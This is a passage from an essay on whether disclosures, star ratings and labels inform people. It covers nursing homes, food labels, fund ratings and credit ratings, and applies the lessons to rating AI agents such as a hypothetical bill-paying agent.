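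Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compared a range of disclosure policies and found that some worked well. They argued that information has an effect when people use it in a decision they already make, and when the organisation disclosing it notices the change in their behaviour and responds. US mortgage lenders, for example, have to report where they lend and to whom. Hardly any home buyers read the data, but community groups could use it to object when a bank that lent little in poor areas needed approval for a merger and so had something to lose.

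The two books disagree mainly about how many disclosures could be made to fit a real decision, and less about whether disclosures go unread. The payday trial is evidence that some can be made to fit, and the fund experiment is evidence that shortening a document isn't enough. Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem to me to have the stronger argument for most consumer products, because there are so many of them. A consumer might pay attention to one warning from the bill agent, but not to a warning from every app on the phone.

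*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a way to ration that attention. Sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. They would have to leave out terms that are at least as good as consumers expect. For example, if a bill-paying agent pays without asking and most customers assume that it asks first, the box would include a warning about this. It would not mention that the agent can read invoices if customers already assume that it can. This approach requires research on what consumers expect, and expectations about AI agents may change quickly.

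### Whether a few readers can protect the rest

Defenders of disclosure also reply that most people don't need to read it. Readers who find a bad term go elsewhere, and a seller who can't tell these readers from other customers has to improve the product for everyone. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied this "informed minority" argument to contracts in 1979, and judges and legal scholars have since used it to argue against regulation.

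Whether it works depends on how many readers there are. Suppose a product sells for a price p and a safer version would cost the seller an extra c per customer. If a share r of customers would read about the worse version and refuse to buy it, and other costs are negligible, the seller earns (1 − r)p per potential customer from the worse version and p − c from the safer one. The safer version is more profitable when

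r > c / p

If safety costs 20% of the price, at least 20% of customers have to read the disclosure to make a seller provide it. Bakos and colleagues used a figure of about 20% for software licences, based on what companies charged for maintenance and support. Of the 3,534 shoppers in their data who started to check out, six (0.17%) had opened the licence. That share of readers could make a seller improve only terms that cost less than 0.17% of the price.

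The researchers also checked whether shoppers had learned about the terms elsewhere. They looked at 25 popular websites with product reviews and consumer news, and in 148,552 shopping visits they found three people who had viewed anything there about licence terms. Earlier research by Marotta-Wurgler found that software licences mostly favoured the seller, but some gave buyers more than the legal minimum. Sellers may have held back out of concern for their reputation, but it is unlikely that they did so because buyers read the terms.

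The argument could work better for AI agents that businesses buy, because the developer's incentive depends on the readers' share of its revenue rather than their number. If the bill agent costs £100 a year and checking each supplier's bank details adds £3, customers who bring in 3% of the revenue could be enough to justify the check, and a single bank might bring in more than that.

However, a large customer can often negotiate its own set-up. The developer could then add the check for the bank but leave it out of the version for small firms, so the bank's careful reading would not protect them. Careful readers also protect other customers only if both want the same things. A bank may care most about having complete logs for its regulator, while a household cares about getting its money back.

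Even expert readers miss important information in disclosures. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports with their earlier ones. Companies mostly repeat the previous text, so a change in wording can be a sign of trouble. According to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, more than 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and changes about lawsuits or top executives were among the most informative. Yet share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. They fell over the following months, as investors gradually learned of the problems. Someone who bet against the companies that changed their reports and bought shares in those that didn't could have earned up to 1.88% a month beyond the usual return for the risk.

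This was public information about some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and anyone who noticed it early could make money. Prices did eventually adjust, so the disclosures had some use. But a delay of several months would matter a great deal when an AI agent has just gained permission to make payments. The new permission would be easier to spot in a form with fixed fields than in a long report, as long as someone compared the new form with the old one.

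### Which relying parties will read

Consumers most resemble the software shoppers. They choose quickly, and few will open a disclosure, however well organised it is. But like the payday borrowers, they also make a specific decision at a specific time, when they let the agent spend their money. They are more likely to read and use one or two facts on the screen where they give that permission than a full Profile on the developer's website.

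A small firm can lose far more than a household, so reading a detailed disclosure may well be worth the effort, but unlike a bank, the firm may have nobody to do it. The asset manager in Voroshilov's simulation could ask its compliance consultant to read the disclosure for one agent, but probably not for every update to a dozen agents.

Large companies, insurers and regulators are more like the people who open company filings almost daily. They have specialists, examine many agents and can learn from earlier mistakes, so they are the most likely to notice a suspicious gap. A standard form would save them a lot of work. *Lazy Prices* suggests that they may still overlook a change in a disclosure they have seen before, particularly if nothing has gone wrong since.

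A person can't read a disclosure when an online shop has only a few seconds to admit or refuse an agent, or when one agent hires another. In these cases, a detailed disclosure is usable only if the shop's or hiring agent's software can process it.

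## How people respond to grades and stars

A rating can improve the choices of people who don't read the details, but only if they follow it and it reflects what matters to them. A study that counts only how many people switch to a higher-rated agent therefore can't show whether the rating helped them. Suppose 1,000 households use a bill-paying agent graded B, and 100 of them switch to a rival because it is newly graded A. If wrong payments cost a household £50 a year with the B agent and £20 with the A agent, those 100 households save £3,000 a year in total. If the A agent earned its grade mainly for good documentation, and its wrong payments cost £60 a year, they lose £1,000 a year.

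### Nursing homes before and after the stars

Nursing Home Compare, a US government website, offers something close to a direct comparison of structured disclosures and summary ratings. It opened in 1998 and covers nearly all the country's nursing homes. By 2008 it listed 19 clinical measures for each home, such as the share of residents with pressure sores, as well as staffing levels and inspection results. In December 2008 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, added an overall rating of one to five stars. The detailed measures stayed on the site in a less prominent place, so the change shows how people respond when a summary is added to detailed information rather than replacing it.

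The measures alone had made little difference to nursing homes' market shares. Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, cite one earlier study that found no meaningful effect and another that found a small one.

The stars had a clearer effect. *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (Werner, Konetzka and Polsky, 2016) examined 2.3 million admissions to 16,147 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. It worked out how many stars each home would have had before the ratings existed, to account for what families already knew about the better homes. After Medicare published the stars, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4%. Market share changed little for homes with two, three or four stars.

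Every home in the country got its stars at the same time, so this study had no control group, and something else that changed in 2009 could have moved patients towards better homes. Perraillon and colleagues dealt with this by comparing homes just above and just below the cutoff between two ratings. The stars depend mostly on inspections. In each state, the 10% of homes with the best inspection results get five stars for inspections, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are divided equally among two, three and four. A home ranked just inside the top third therefore gets four stars and one ranked just outside it gets three, although their inspection records are almost the same. Homes could not have aimed to finish just above a cutoff, because Medicare had not yet published the formula.

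The researchers took homes within three percentile points of a boundary and compared their admissions in the first half of 2009 with those in the first half of 2008.

| Boundary | Effect of the extra star on admissions | Effect in homes less than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| One star to two | No clear effect | −3.1% |
| Two to three | +3.6% | +7.1% |
| Three to four | +4.7% | +4.9% |
| Four to five | +2.1% (weak evidence) | +4.5% |

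A home with 180 admissions a year would gain about nine more from a fourth star. A second star brought no gain, which is compatible with the 8% loss that Werner and colleagues found for one-star homes, since families who avoid one-star homes may avoid two-star homes too.

The differences between stars are not robust, though. These figures come from the roughly 60% of homes whose overall rating matched their inspection rating, and the gains shrink to between 1% and 2% when all homes are included. They also mostly disappear when the comparison includes homes further from the boundary. A conference version of the study, *Evaluating the Effects of Five-star Composite Ratings of Nursing Homes* (Perraillon, 2014), reported the strongest gains from the second and fifth stars, almost the reverse of the published result. Together with the larger shifts in market share, the study still makes it likely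 that stars attract patients, but it doesn't establish which star attracts the most.

The comparison also shows that ratings can exaggerate small differences. Homes just above and just below a star cutoff are nearly identical, so patients who chose a home for its extra star probably got no better care.

### Unequal benefits

Families often choose a nursing home with advice from the hospital staff who plan patients' discharge. In a 2004 survey that Perraillon and colleagues cite, 28% of these staff used Nursing Home Compare, though their advice helps only people who can act on it.

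Konetzka, Grabowski and colleagues (2015), in *Nursing home 5-star rating system exacerbates disparities in quality, by payer source*, studied residents who had both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over time, both these residents and others lived in better-rated homes. But by 2010 the shift towards top-rated homes was substantially smaller among the poorer residents, so the gap between the two groups had grown. The poorer residents gained largely because homes improved their ratings, not because they chose different homes. One reason seems to be that highly rated homes tend to be near affluent areas.

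Something similar seems to have happened with home health agencies. In *Potentially More Out of Reach*, Fashaw-Walters, Rahman and colleagues compared who used the better agencies before and after Medicare introduced star ratings. According to LeadingAge's *Home Health Public Reporting May Exacerbate Inequalities, Research Says*, use of those agencies rose for most groups but not for Hispanic or Asian American patients, and the gap between low-income and higher-income patients widened.

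Customers of AI agents will also differ in how freely they can choose. If a small firm's accounting software works with only one bill agent, the firm may not be able to act on a low grade for that agent. It could still benefit if the grade led the developer to improve what the firm needs from the agent, and not just the score.

### What the nursing-home stars measure

None of these results depends on whether the stars are accurate. Their accuracy depends partly on the formula. A home starts with its inspection stars. It gains a star if its staffing rating is four or five stars and higher than its inspection rating, and loses one if its staffing rating is one star. It then gains a star if its clinical rating is five stars, or loses one if that rating is one star. A home with three stars for inspections, four for staffing and five for clinical care ends up with five overall. At the time, homes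 reported their own staffing and clinical figures with little checking, so two of those five stars could depend on the home's own reports. Homes also had a significant incentive to improve their ratings, as Brookings (2016) points out.

The clinical score was also poorly suited to many patients. Seven of its ten measures described long-stay residents and three described short-stay patients, but 92% of the admissions that Werner and colleagues studied were for short-term care after an acute illness. A family seeking three weeks of rehabilitation after a hip operation was using a score based mostly on the care of permanent residents.

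Medicare relied on experts to decide how much each measure should count. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star*, tested how different the ratings would be if residents and their families decided. They surveyed 4,310 people, nine in ten of them relatives of residents, with questions such as whether they would travel another 30 minutes to visit a home where 10% fewer residents had pressure sores. They used the answers to calculate a weight for each measure, then rated 10,676 homes twice on the same measures, once with Medicare's method and once with the families' weights.

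Their results imply that the two ratings gave the same number of stars to about 42% of homes, compared with about 22% expected by chance. The ratings differed by one star for another 41% and by at least two for the rest. Of the homes with five stars under Medicare's method, 63% also had five under the families' weights.

Weights seem to matter more for nursing home ratings than they did among the ESG raters. A nursing home's results on different measures are often unrelated, so changing the weights moves many homes up or down.

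Using the families' average weights would not solve the problem for each family. Mukamel and colleagues found earlier that when people built a personal rating from the separate measures, their choice of home matched the official stars only a third of the time. This suggests that many people would disagree with the star rating's priorities if they knew them. It doesn't prove that those who chose differently chose well, since experts may know better than families which measures predict good care.

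Research is mixed on whether the stars predict anything outside the formula. In favour of the stars, Yu, Qiu and Rose (2021), in *Higher Star, Better Performance in US Nursing Homes during the Covid-19 Pandemic?*, found that the ratings of 13,494 homes were related to Covid-19 cases and deaths among their residents, after allowing for differences such as size and ownership. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned With the Quality*, found that Ohio homes with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars, though the match was far from exact.

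Other results are less encouraging. Nursing homes that gained stars did not show matching improvements in preventable hospital admissions, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Skilled Nursing Outcomes Don’t Always Improve Along with Star Rating Gains* (2018). *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores, and Overall Nursing* reports that stars calculated from complaint investigations alone differed considerably from the overall inspection stars, so the overall stars may hide what families complained about. Each state also grades its inspections on its own curve, so five stars in one state may not mean the same as five in another, according to *Meaning of a 5-Star Rating for Nursing Homes Differs by State* (2019).

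*Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* goes further and calls the stars an unreliable measure, because they hardly separate good performers from bad ones after accounting for the underlying measures. That test seems too harsh. Even an excellent summary might fail it, because a summary can't be expected to add much for a reader who already has everything it summarises. A fairer criticism is that the stars are a moderately good guide to quality and families can't easily tell how good.

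### Four food labels in French supermarkets

Medicare changed its website for the whole country at once and tried only one kind of summary. French health authorities asked researchers to compare four food labels, two summary ratings and two structured disclosures, in a randomised trial. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. In the autumn of 2016, the researchers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 supermarkets. They tested each label in ten stores and left another 20 stores without stickers. The products were breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza, and all kept the compulsory nutrition table on the back.

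Two of the labels were summaries:

- **Nutri-Score** gives each product a grade from A to E, shown on a colour scale from green to dark orange.
- **SENS** puts it in one of four coloured categories, with advice such as to eat it "occasionally or in small quantity".

The other two gave separate figures for energy and for nutrients such as fat, sugars and salt:

- **Nutri-Couleurs** colours each figure red, amber or green.
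- **Nutri-Repère** shows each as a blue bar, with its share of an adult's daily requirement.

The researchers used loyalty-card records to compare what 171,827 shoppers bought with what they had bought in the same weeks of 2015. They started counting in the fifth week, after the novelty had worn off. They measured how healthy each basket was with a British score that runs from −15 for the best foods to +40 for the worst. They also asked shoppers in some stores to rank three products by nutritional quality before and during the trial.

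| Label | Purchases of the healthiest third of products | Change in basket score (lower is healthier) | Shoppers who ranked three foods correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (summary) | +14.4% | −0.142 | 56% before, 89% during |
| SENS (summary) | About +4%, not significant | −0.062 | 65% before, 79% during |
| Nutri-Couleurs (by nutrient) | +8.0%, weak evidence | −0.115 | 61% before, 28% during |
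| Nutri-Repère (by nutrient) | About +6%, not significant | −0.024 | 61% before, 21% during |

Nutri-Score did best on every measure, but its effect was small. Shoppers bought more of the healthiest products without buying fewer of the least healthy ones. Their baskets improved by 2.5%, but none of the four basket results was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 2.5% figure also depends on the British scale's arbitrary zero point. The change was only 0.02 of the standard deviation across products. It could still matter if it lasted and extended to the whole diet, since a one-point difference on that scale is associated with a 16% higher risk of obesity in men.

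#### Summaries against details

Summarising does not seem to be what makes a label work. SENS and Nutri-Score are both summary labels, but SENS did significantly worse at increasing purchases of the healthiest products, and its estimated effect was smaller than that of the nutrient-by-nutrient Nutri-Couleurs. When Dubois and colleagues compared the two summary labels as a group with the two detailed ones, they found no significant difference in either purchases or baskets.

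The trial also does not show that summarising has no effect. Nutri-Score and SENS differ in their colours, their number of categories, and their use of letters or advice. Nutri-Score also displays the whole scale, so a shopper who sees a C can see that two better grades exist. Each label came from a different team as a finished design, so the researchers could not change one feature at a time. Isolating the effect of summarising would require labels that are otherwise alike.

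The trial may also have favored Nutri-Score, because its grades come from an adapted version of the British score that the researchers used to judge the baskets and to decide which ranking of the three foods was correct. SENS uses a different formula. Studies in France give the British score some independent support, having linked it to later cancer and heart disease. But the trial was more a test of whether shoppers follow a label than of whether the label is right.

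The summaries did best on the ranking test. Guessing would put three foods in the right order about 17% of the time, and shoppers using Nutri-Repère did little better. They had done much better before the trial, when interviewers pointed them to the table on the back. They may have done poorly with Nutri-Repère because it gives figures per suggested portion, while the British score uses 100 grams. Separate figures on a label, then, can mislead readers when the units don't suit the comparison.

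However, better understanding did not reliably lead to healthier purchases. SENS made shoppers better at ranking foods by healthiness without clearly changing what they bought. Nutri-Couleurs made them much worse at ranking, yet they seem to have bought slightly healthier food. An experiment that only asks people which of two AI agents has the better grade would therefore reveal little about which one they would install.

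#### Smaller effects than in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues had tested the same four labels on people who shopped from a catalogue and had to buy some of what they chose. Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points, almost 19 times as much as in the supermarkets. For the four labels together, the effects were about 17 times as large in the laboratory as in the supermarkets.

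Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons. The laboratory participants knew that researchers were watching them, and they had seen the same catalogue without labels a few minutes earlier. The laboratory labels covered every product, whereas food companies could keep their products out of the supermarket trial. Supermarket shoppers did not avoid the unlabelled products, although companies with healthy food would have had more reason to take part. That fits the experiments of Jin and colleagues, in which people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

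The trial found the largest effect among fresh prepared foods, where the healthiest and least healthy products differ most. A grade helps more when the options range from very good to very bad, as they might among the first agents in a new market. The trial covered only four kinds of food, though, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

The trial could not measure how companies would respond to a permanent label. INSEAD Knowledge's *What's Up Front?*, written by two of the researchers, suggests that the main benefit may come from companies changing their recipes to get a better grade, in which case shoppers could benefit even if hardly any of them use the label.

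### Stars and globes for investment funds

Investors are easier to study than patients or shoppers, because researchers can see both where they put their money and how the investment turned out. Morningstar, a US research company, gives funds one to five stars based on their past returns, adjusted for risk and sales charges. The top 10% of funds in each group get five stars and the bottom 10% get one.

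In *Star Power* (2008), Diane Del Guercio and Paula Tkac measured how Morningstar's star ratings affect the money investors put into funds. They followed 3,388 US share funds from November 1996 to October 1999. Morningstar first rates a fund when it is three years old, so they could compare the money invested after that rating with the amount predicted by the fund's performance and other features. A first rating of five stars brought in an extra $26 million over six months, 53% more than expected. Later upgrades also led investors to put money in, and downgrades led them to take it out.

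*What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (Itzhak Ben-David, Jiacui Li, Andrea Rossi and Yang Song, 2022) found that Morningstar's stars explained where investors put their money better than several measures of return adjusted for market risk. These measures compare a fund's return with what an investor could have made by taking the same risk with an index fund. For example, if the market rises 10%, a fund that moves one and a half times as much as the market should rise 15%, ignoring interest, so a manager whose fund rises only 13% has done badly. Investors also chased recent returns, and the paper found no evidence that they allowed for common sources of risk.

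*Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (2022), by the same four researchers, provides even clearer evidence that investors follow the stars themselves. Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked funds with different investment styles against each other. When shares in small companies did well, most funds that specialised in them got high ratings, and investors put large sums into them. Morningstar then began to rank funds only against others with a similar style. The funds' records were the same as before, and few investors can have known about the new formula, but investors almost immediately stopped moving their money into whichever style had recently performed best.

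#### Whether the favoured funds did better

*Morningstar Ratings and Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake and Morey, 2000) found that funds with low ratings generally performed poorly afterwards, but found little evidence that five-star funds did better than those with three or four stars. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *The Morningstar Mirage* (2017) reported that only 12% of five-star funds earned five stars for their performance over the next five years, while 10% earned one star. Since Morningstar gives five stars to a tenth of funds, 12% is barely better than chance.

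Morningstar's stars can be calculated correctly and still mislead investors, because they describe past returns and investors treat those as a guide to future ones. A grade for the bill agent would have the same problem if it summarised last year's tests and the developer had since replaced the model. The results also suggest that a low rating may deserve more attention than a high one, perhaps because some causes of poor performance, such as high fees, persist from year to year. A permission that lets an agent pay without approval would persist in the same way.

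In March 2016, Morningstar also began rating more than 20,000 funds on sustainability, giving each one to five "globes" based on how the companies it held handled environmental, social and governance issues. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) treated the sudden launch as a natural experiment and compared money flows into funds with different numbers of globes. Over the following months, five-globe funds gained more than $24 billion because of their rating, and one-globe funds lost more than $12 billion. Investors mostly ignored the differences between two, three and four globes. They also paid little attention to the more detailed sustainability scores that Morningstar published with the globes, much as families had made little use of the detailed nursing-home measures.

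Hartzmark and Sussman also found in an experiment that people expected funds with five globes to have higher returns. They found no evidence that real five-globe funds outperformed one-globe funds. That might not bother an investor who wanted to avoid polluting companies, but it would disappoint one who took the globes as a sign of higher returns. Even the investor avoiding polluters had reason for caution, because the globes relied on company ratings from Sustainalytics, one of the six raters whose frequent disagreements Berg and colleagues measured. Another rater's data could have given the five globes to different funds.

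### Labels for AI products and connected devices

In the closest experiment on AI products, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) asked 102 people, with an average age of 27, how much they trusted an imaginary voice assistant and an imaginary smart fridge. They rated each product first without a label, then with one that described its data security and privacy as low, medium or high. Higher levels made people trust the product more and feel less anxious about it. They trusted an unlabelled product about as much as one with a medium label, although they knew nothing about the unlabelled product's security.

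Some of the labels were mainly graphics and others were text. The text labels produced more trust, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for a higher level when the labels were mainly graphics. Every label gave only one of three levels, so Pfeuffer compared two rating designs, not a rating with a set of facts. Because the products didn't exist, the study couldn't test whether the labels led people to trust the wrong one.

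Research on internet-connected devices has tested both ratings and details, but mostly in separate experiments. Johnson and colleagues, in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), had people choose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to choose a device if it had a label, unless the label implied weak security. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people individual facts from a proposed privacy and security label. People generally saw more risk where the experts who designed the label intended, such as when a company would sell their data, but this didn't always make them less willing to buy the device.

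People can evidently respond to either a grade or a list of facts, but none of these three experiments shows which would lead more of them to the safer product. If labels for AI lose as much of their effect outside the laboratory as food labels did, any difference between the two could be hard to detect.

There is good evidence, including from real admissions and investments, that people follow ratings, although the response is often small. The evidence that ratings track what matters to people is much weaker, and this has to be established separately for each rating. Medicare had inspection reports from every home and Morningstar had complete records of returns, yet their stars were still an uncertain guide to the care or profit that people could expect. Anyone who rates AI agents today has far less evidence about the losses that agents cause in use. The accuracy figures in the experiment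 by Erlei and colleagues measured exactly what the participants needed, but a general trust score may not match a particular firm's needs as closely.

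## Why credit ratings failed and what carries over to AI agents

Credit ratings are the best-documented case of a whole market relying on summary ratings that proved badly wrong. Each is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA at the top to C or D at the bottom. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business, and the issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt) usually pays them. Fitch estimated that 0.19% of company bonds rated AAA default within ten years, compared with 7.26% of those rated BBB− (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, *The Economics of Structured Finance*, 2009).

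### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, banks turned large numbers of mortgages, many of them to people with poor credit records, into securities with the top credit rating. They pooled the loans, divided the claims on the pool into slices called tranches, and fixed the order in which the tranches would take losses. The bottom tranche loses money first, and the top tranche loses money only after all the tranches below it have lost everything.

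Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The bottom slice loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the top slice only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the top slice is ten times as safe as the bonds themselves. In general, if each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, then

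Probability that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.2, the top slice has a 2.8% chance of default. With a correlation of 1, the bonds always default together, so the top slice is as risky as either bond.

Banks also pooled the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and sliced them again, creating securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). By 2007 about 60% of all such "structured" products had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

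Then US house prices fell. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 slices that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches (steps on the rating scale), roughly the distance from AAA to A. Of 30 AAA slices of CDOs that the bank Merrill Lynch had sold in 2007, 27 fell all the way below investment grade.

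### Loans that failed together

The agencies' models underestimated how many mortgages would default at the same time. In the CDOs that did worst, about 70% of the assets were housing loans in one form or another, and most of the rest were slices of other CDOs with the same exposure. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. A national fall in house prices could therefore hit nearly all the assets in these CDOs.

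Slicing a pool twice made such mistakes much more costly. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The top slice of each pool, with 88% of the money, qualified for AAA and the middle slice for BBB−. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and cut them up again, and everything except the bottom 6% qualified for AAA. If the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the new middle slice fell from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, it lost half its expected value. The top slice of an original pool lost almost nothing at 10%, so the method could produce safe securities, but only if the raters didn't rely too heavily on their estimates. The raters also had little history on which to base those estimates, because lending to people with poor credit was a recent business.

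Not all of these errors were bad luck, because issuers had a reason to prefer the rater with the most lenient assumptions, so a modelling error could bring in business. For example, S&P's model for CDOs of company debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In 2005, analysts at the bank Wachovia called this "outdated and implausible" and were not surprised that S&P dominated that part of the market.

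### Payment by the issuer

Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds can be compared before and after S&P's switch. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as when the bond was likely to bring in a larger fee.

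This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but the average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, far too small to explain the collapse of 2007–8 by itself. It also doesn't rule out that S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been an agency's customers for longer had better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often, which gives more reason to suspect leniency.

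Other conflicts of interest would remain if issuers stopped paying for ratings. Two investment companies together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from other companies in which these shareholders had important stakes. Investors who pay for ratings can also want inflated ones. Regulation makes highly rated bonds cheaper for many investors to hold, so they gain if a high-yielding bond also has a good grade. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

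### Grades above the model's own result

Raters could also overrule their models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs that one of the three big agencies had rated between 1997 and 2007. The AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's model implied. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA slices. In the bottom fifth, the model implied AAA for 42.6% of the money, but the agency gave AAA to 69.4%.

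Griffin and Tang found that the CDOs with the largest adjustments did worse afterwards. Expert judgement can improve on a model, for instance by recognising that a CDO has an unusually good manager, but neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained these adjustments. The agency had also applied a looser default standard than the one it published. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and published standard, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average.

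### Shopping, catering and competition

Ratings shopping means asking several raters for a verdict and publishing only the best. It can mislead buyers even if every rater is honest. Suppose the bill-paying agent deserves a score of 70 but needs 75 to pass, and each rater's score is typically off by about 5 points in either direction. One rater would pass it about 16% of the time. If the developer can try three raters who make unrelated mistakes, at least one would pass it about 40% of the time.

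Catering occurs when a rating agency that fears losing a customer relaxes its judgement to match a more lenient competitor. The difference between shopping and catering matters for reform, because publishing every rating the issuer requested would expose shopping but might not reveal catering.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than similar ones with more ratings, which suggests that some issuers had picked the most generous agency. But more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, so this kind of ratings shopping can't account for most of the failure.

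*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite pattern in 2,790 CDOs. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had accepted slightly lower interest on the slices with two ratings. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and continued to June 2010, whereas Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Only 11% of the CDOs in the 2013 study had a single rater, so its comparison rests on a small and perhaps unusual group.

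More direct evidence of catering comes from 716 CDOs for which both Moody's and S&P's assumptions were available. The agencies' estimates differed on average by 30% for default probability and 57% for correlation, yet they nearly always agreed on which slices were AAA. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted about 7% more than its own model supported. S&P's later downgrades were more severe than Moody's for the CDOs that S&P had originally considered riskier. Agreement between two raters may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, and the close agreement among credit ratings, which ESG ratings lack, does not prove that credit ratings are right.

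Individual raters had limited power to refuse questionable deals. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis about the only one he had been able to turn down. The banker took that deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

The evidence that competition damaged ratings is weaker for ordinary company bonds than for CDOs. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew more with those where it grew less. As Fitch's share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings predicted default less well. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated above it where Fitch's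 share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

### Rules that made a high rating valuable

Many investors had to care about ratings whether or not they believed them. A US rule barred state savings associations from holding corporate bonds below investment grade. A presentation published by Competition Policy International contrasts this rule with a disclaimer that users should not rely on any credit rating. Banks and insurers could also hold less capital against highly rated assets. An investor who could not buy a risky loan with a B rating could buy an AAA slice of a pool of such loans.

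*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), a theoretical paper by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, shows how rules that reward high grades can make ratings uninformative. If a high grade brings a large enough advantage under the rules, issuers will pay for it even if it gives investors no information. The rater can then earn more by giving everyone a high grade than by paying to find out who deserves one. A smaller advantage does not necessarily have this effect, and under some conditions it can make ratings more informative.

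The rules explain only part of the demand for AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that money market funds could hold any of the top three grades, yet banks produced far more AAA than AA. They suggest that many investors thought of AAA as riskless and everything else as risky.

Ratings can also influence investors when no regulation relies on them. In 1909, John Moody published the first letter grades for railway bonds. No regulation used them, and investors could have worked most of them out from public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody's grade was lower than a bond's price implied, investors began to demand a higher return. Removing ratings from the law therefore wouldn't stop people from relying on them.

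### Why ratings of company bonds did better

The same agencies did much better with ordinary company bonds, using the same letter grades and also charging the issuer. In 2002, after a recession and a wave of bankruptcies, Moody's downgraded 30% of the company bonds it rated, but the average downgrade was only 1.8 notches. Payment by the issuer therefore can't by itself explain what happened to CDOs.

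The agencies had about a century of experience rating companies and could assess each one separately, without estimating how many would fail together. It was also harder to design a company to earn a particular grade. A carmaker can't easily rearrange its factories to reach AAA, but bankers could change the contents and slices of a CDO before selling it. Griffin and Tang note that the bankers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. Structured products had also become the agencies' largest business, bringing in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from company bonds.

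Even the failed ratings contained some information. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think tank paper defending the practice of issuers paying for their ratings, reports that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs had lower default rates over ten years. But if AAA securities defaulted 10% of the time and BBB securities 40%, the ranking would be correct and the AAA grade would still be badly misleading.

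### What the reforms changed

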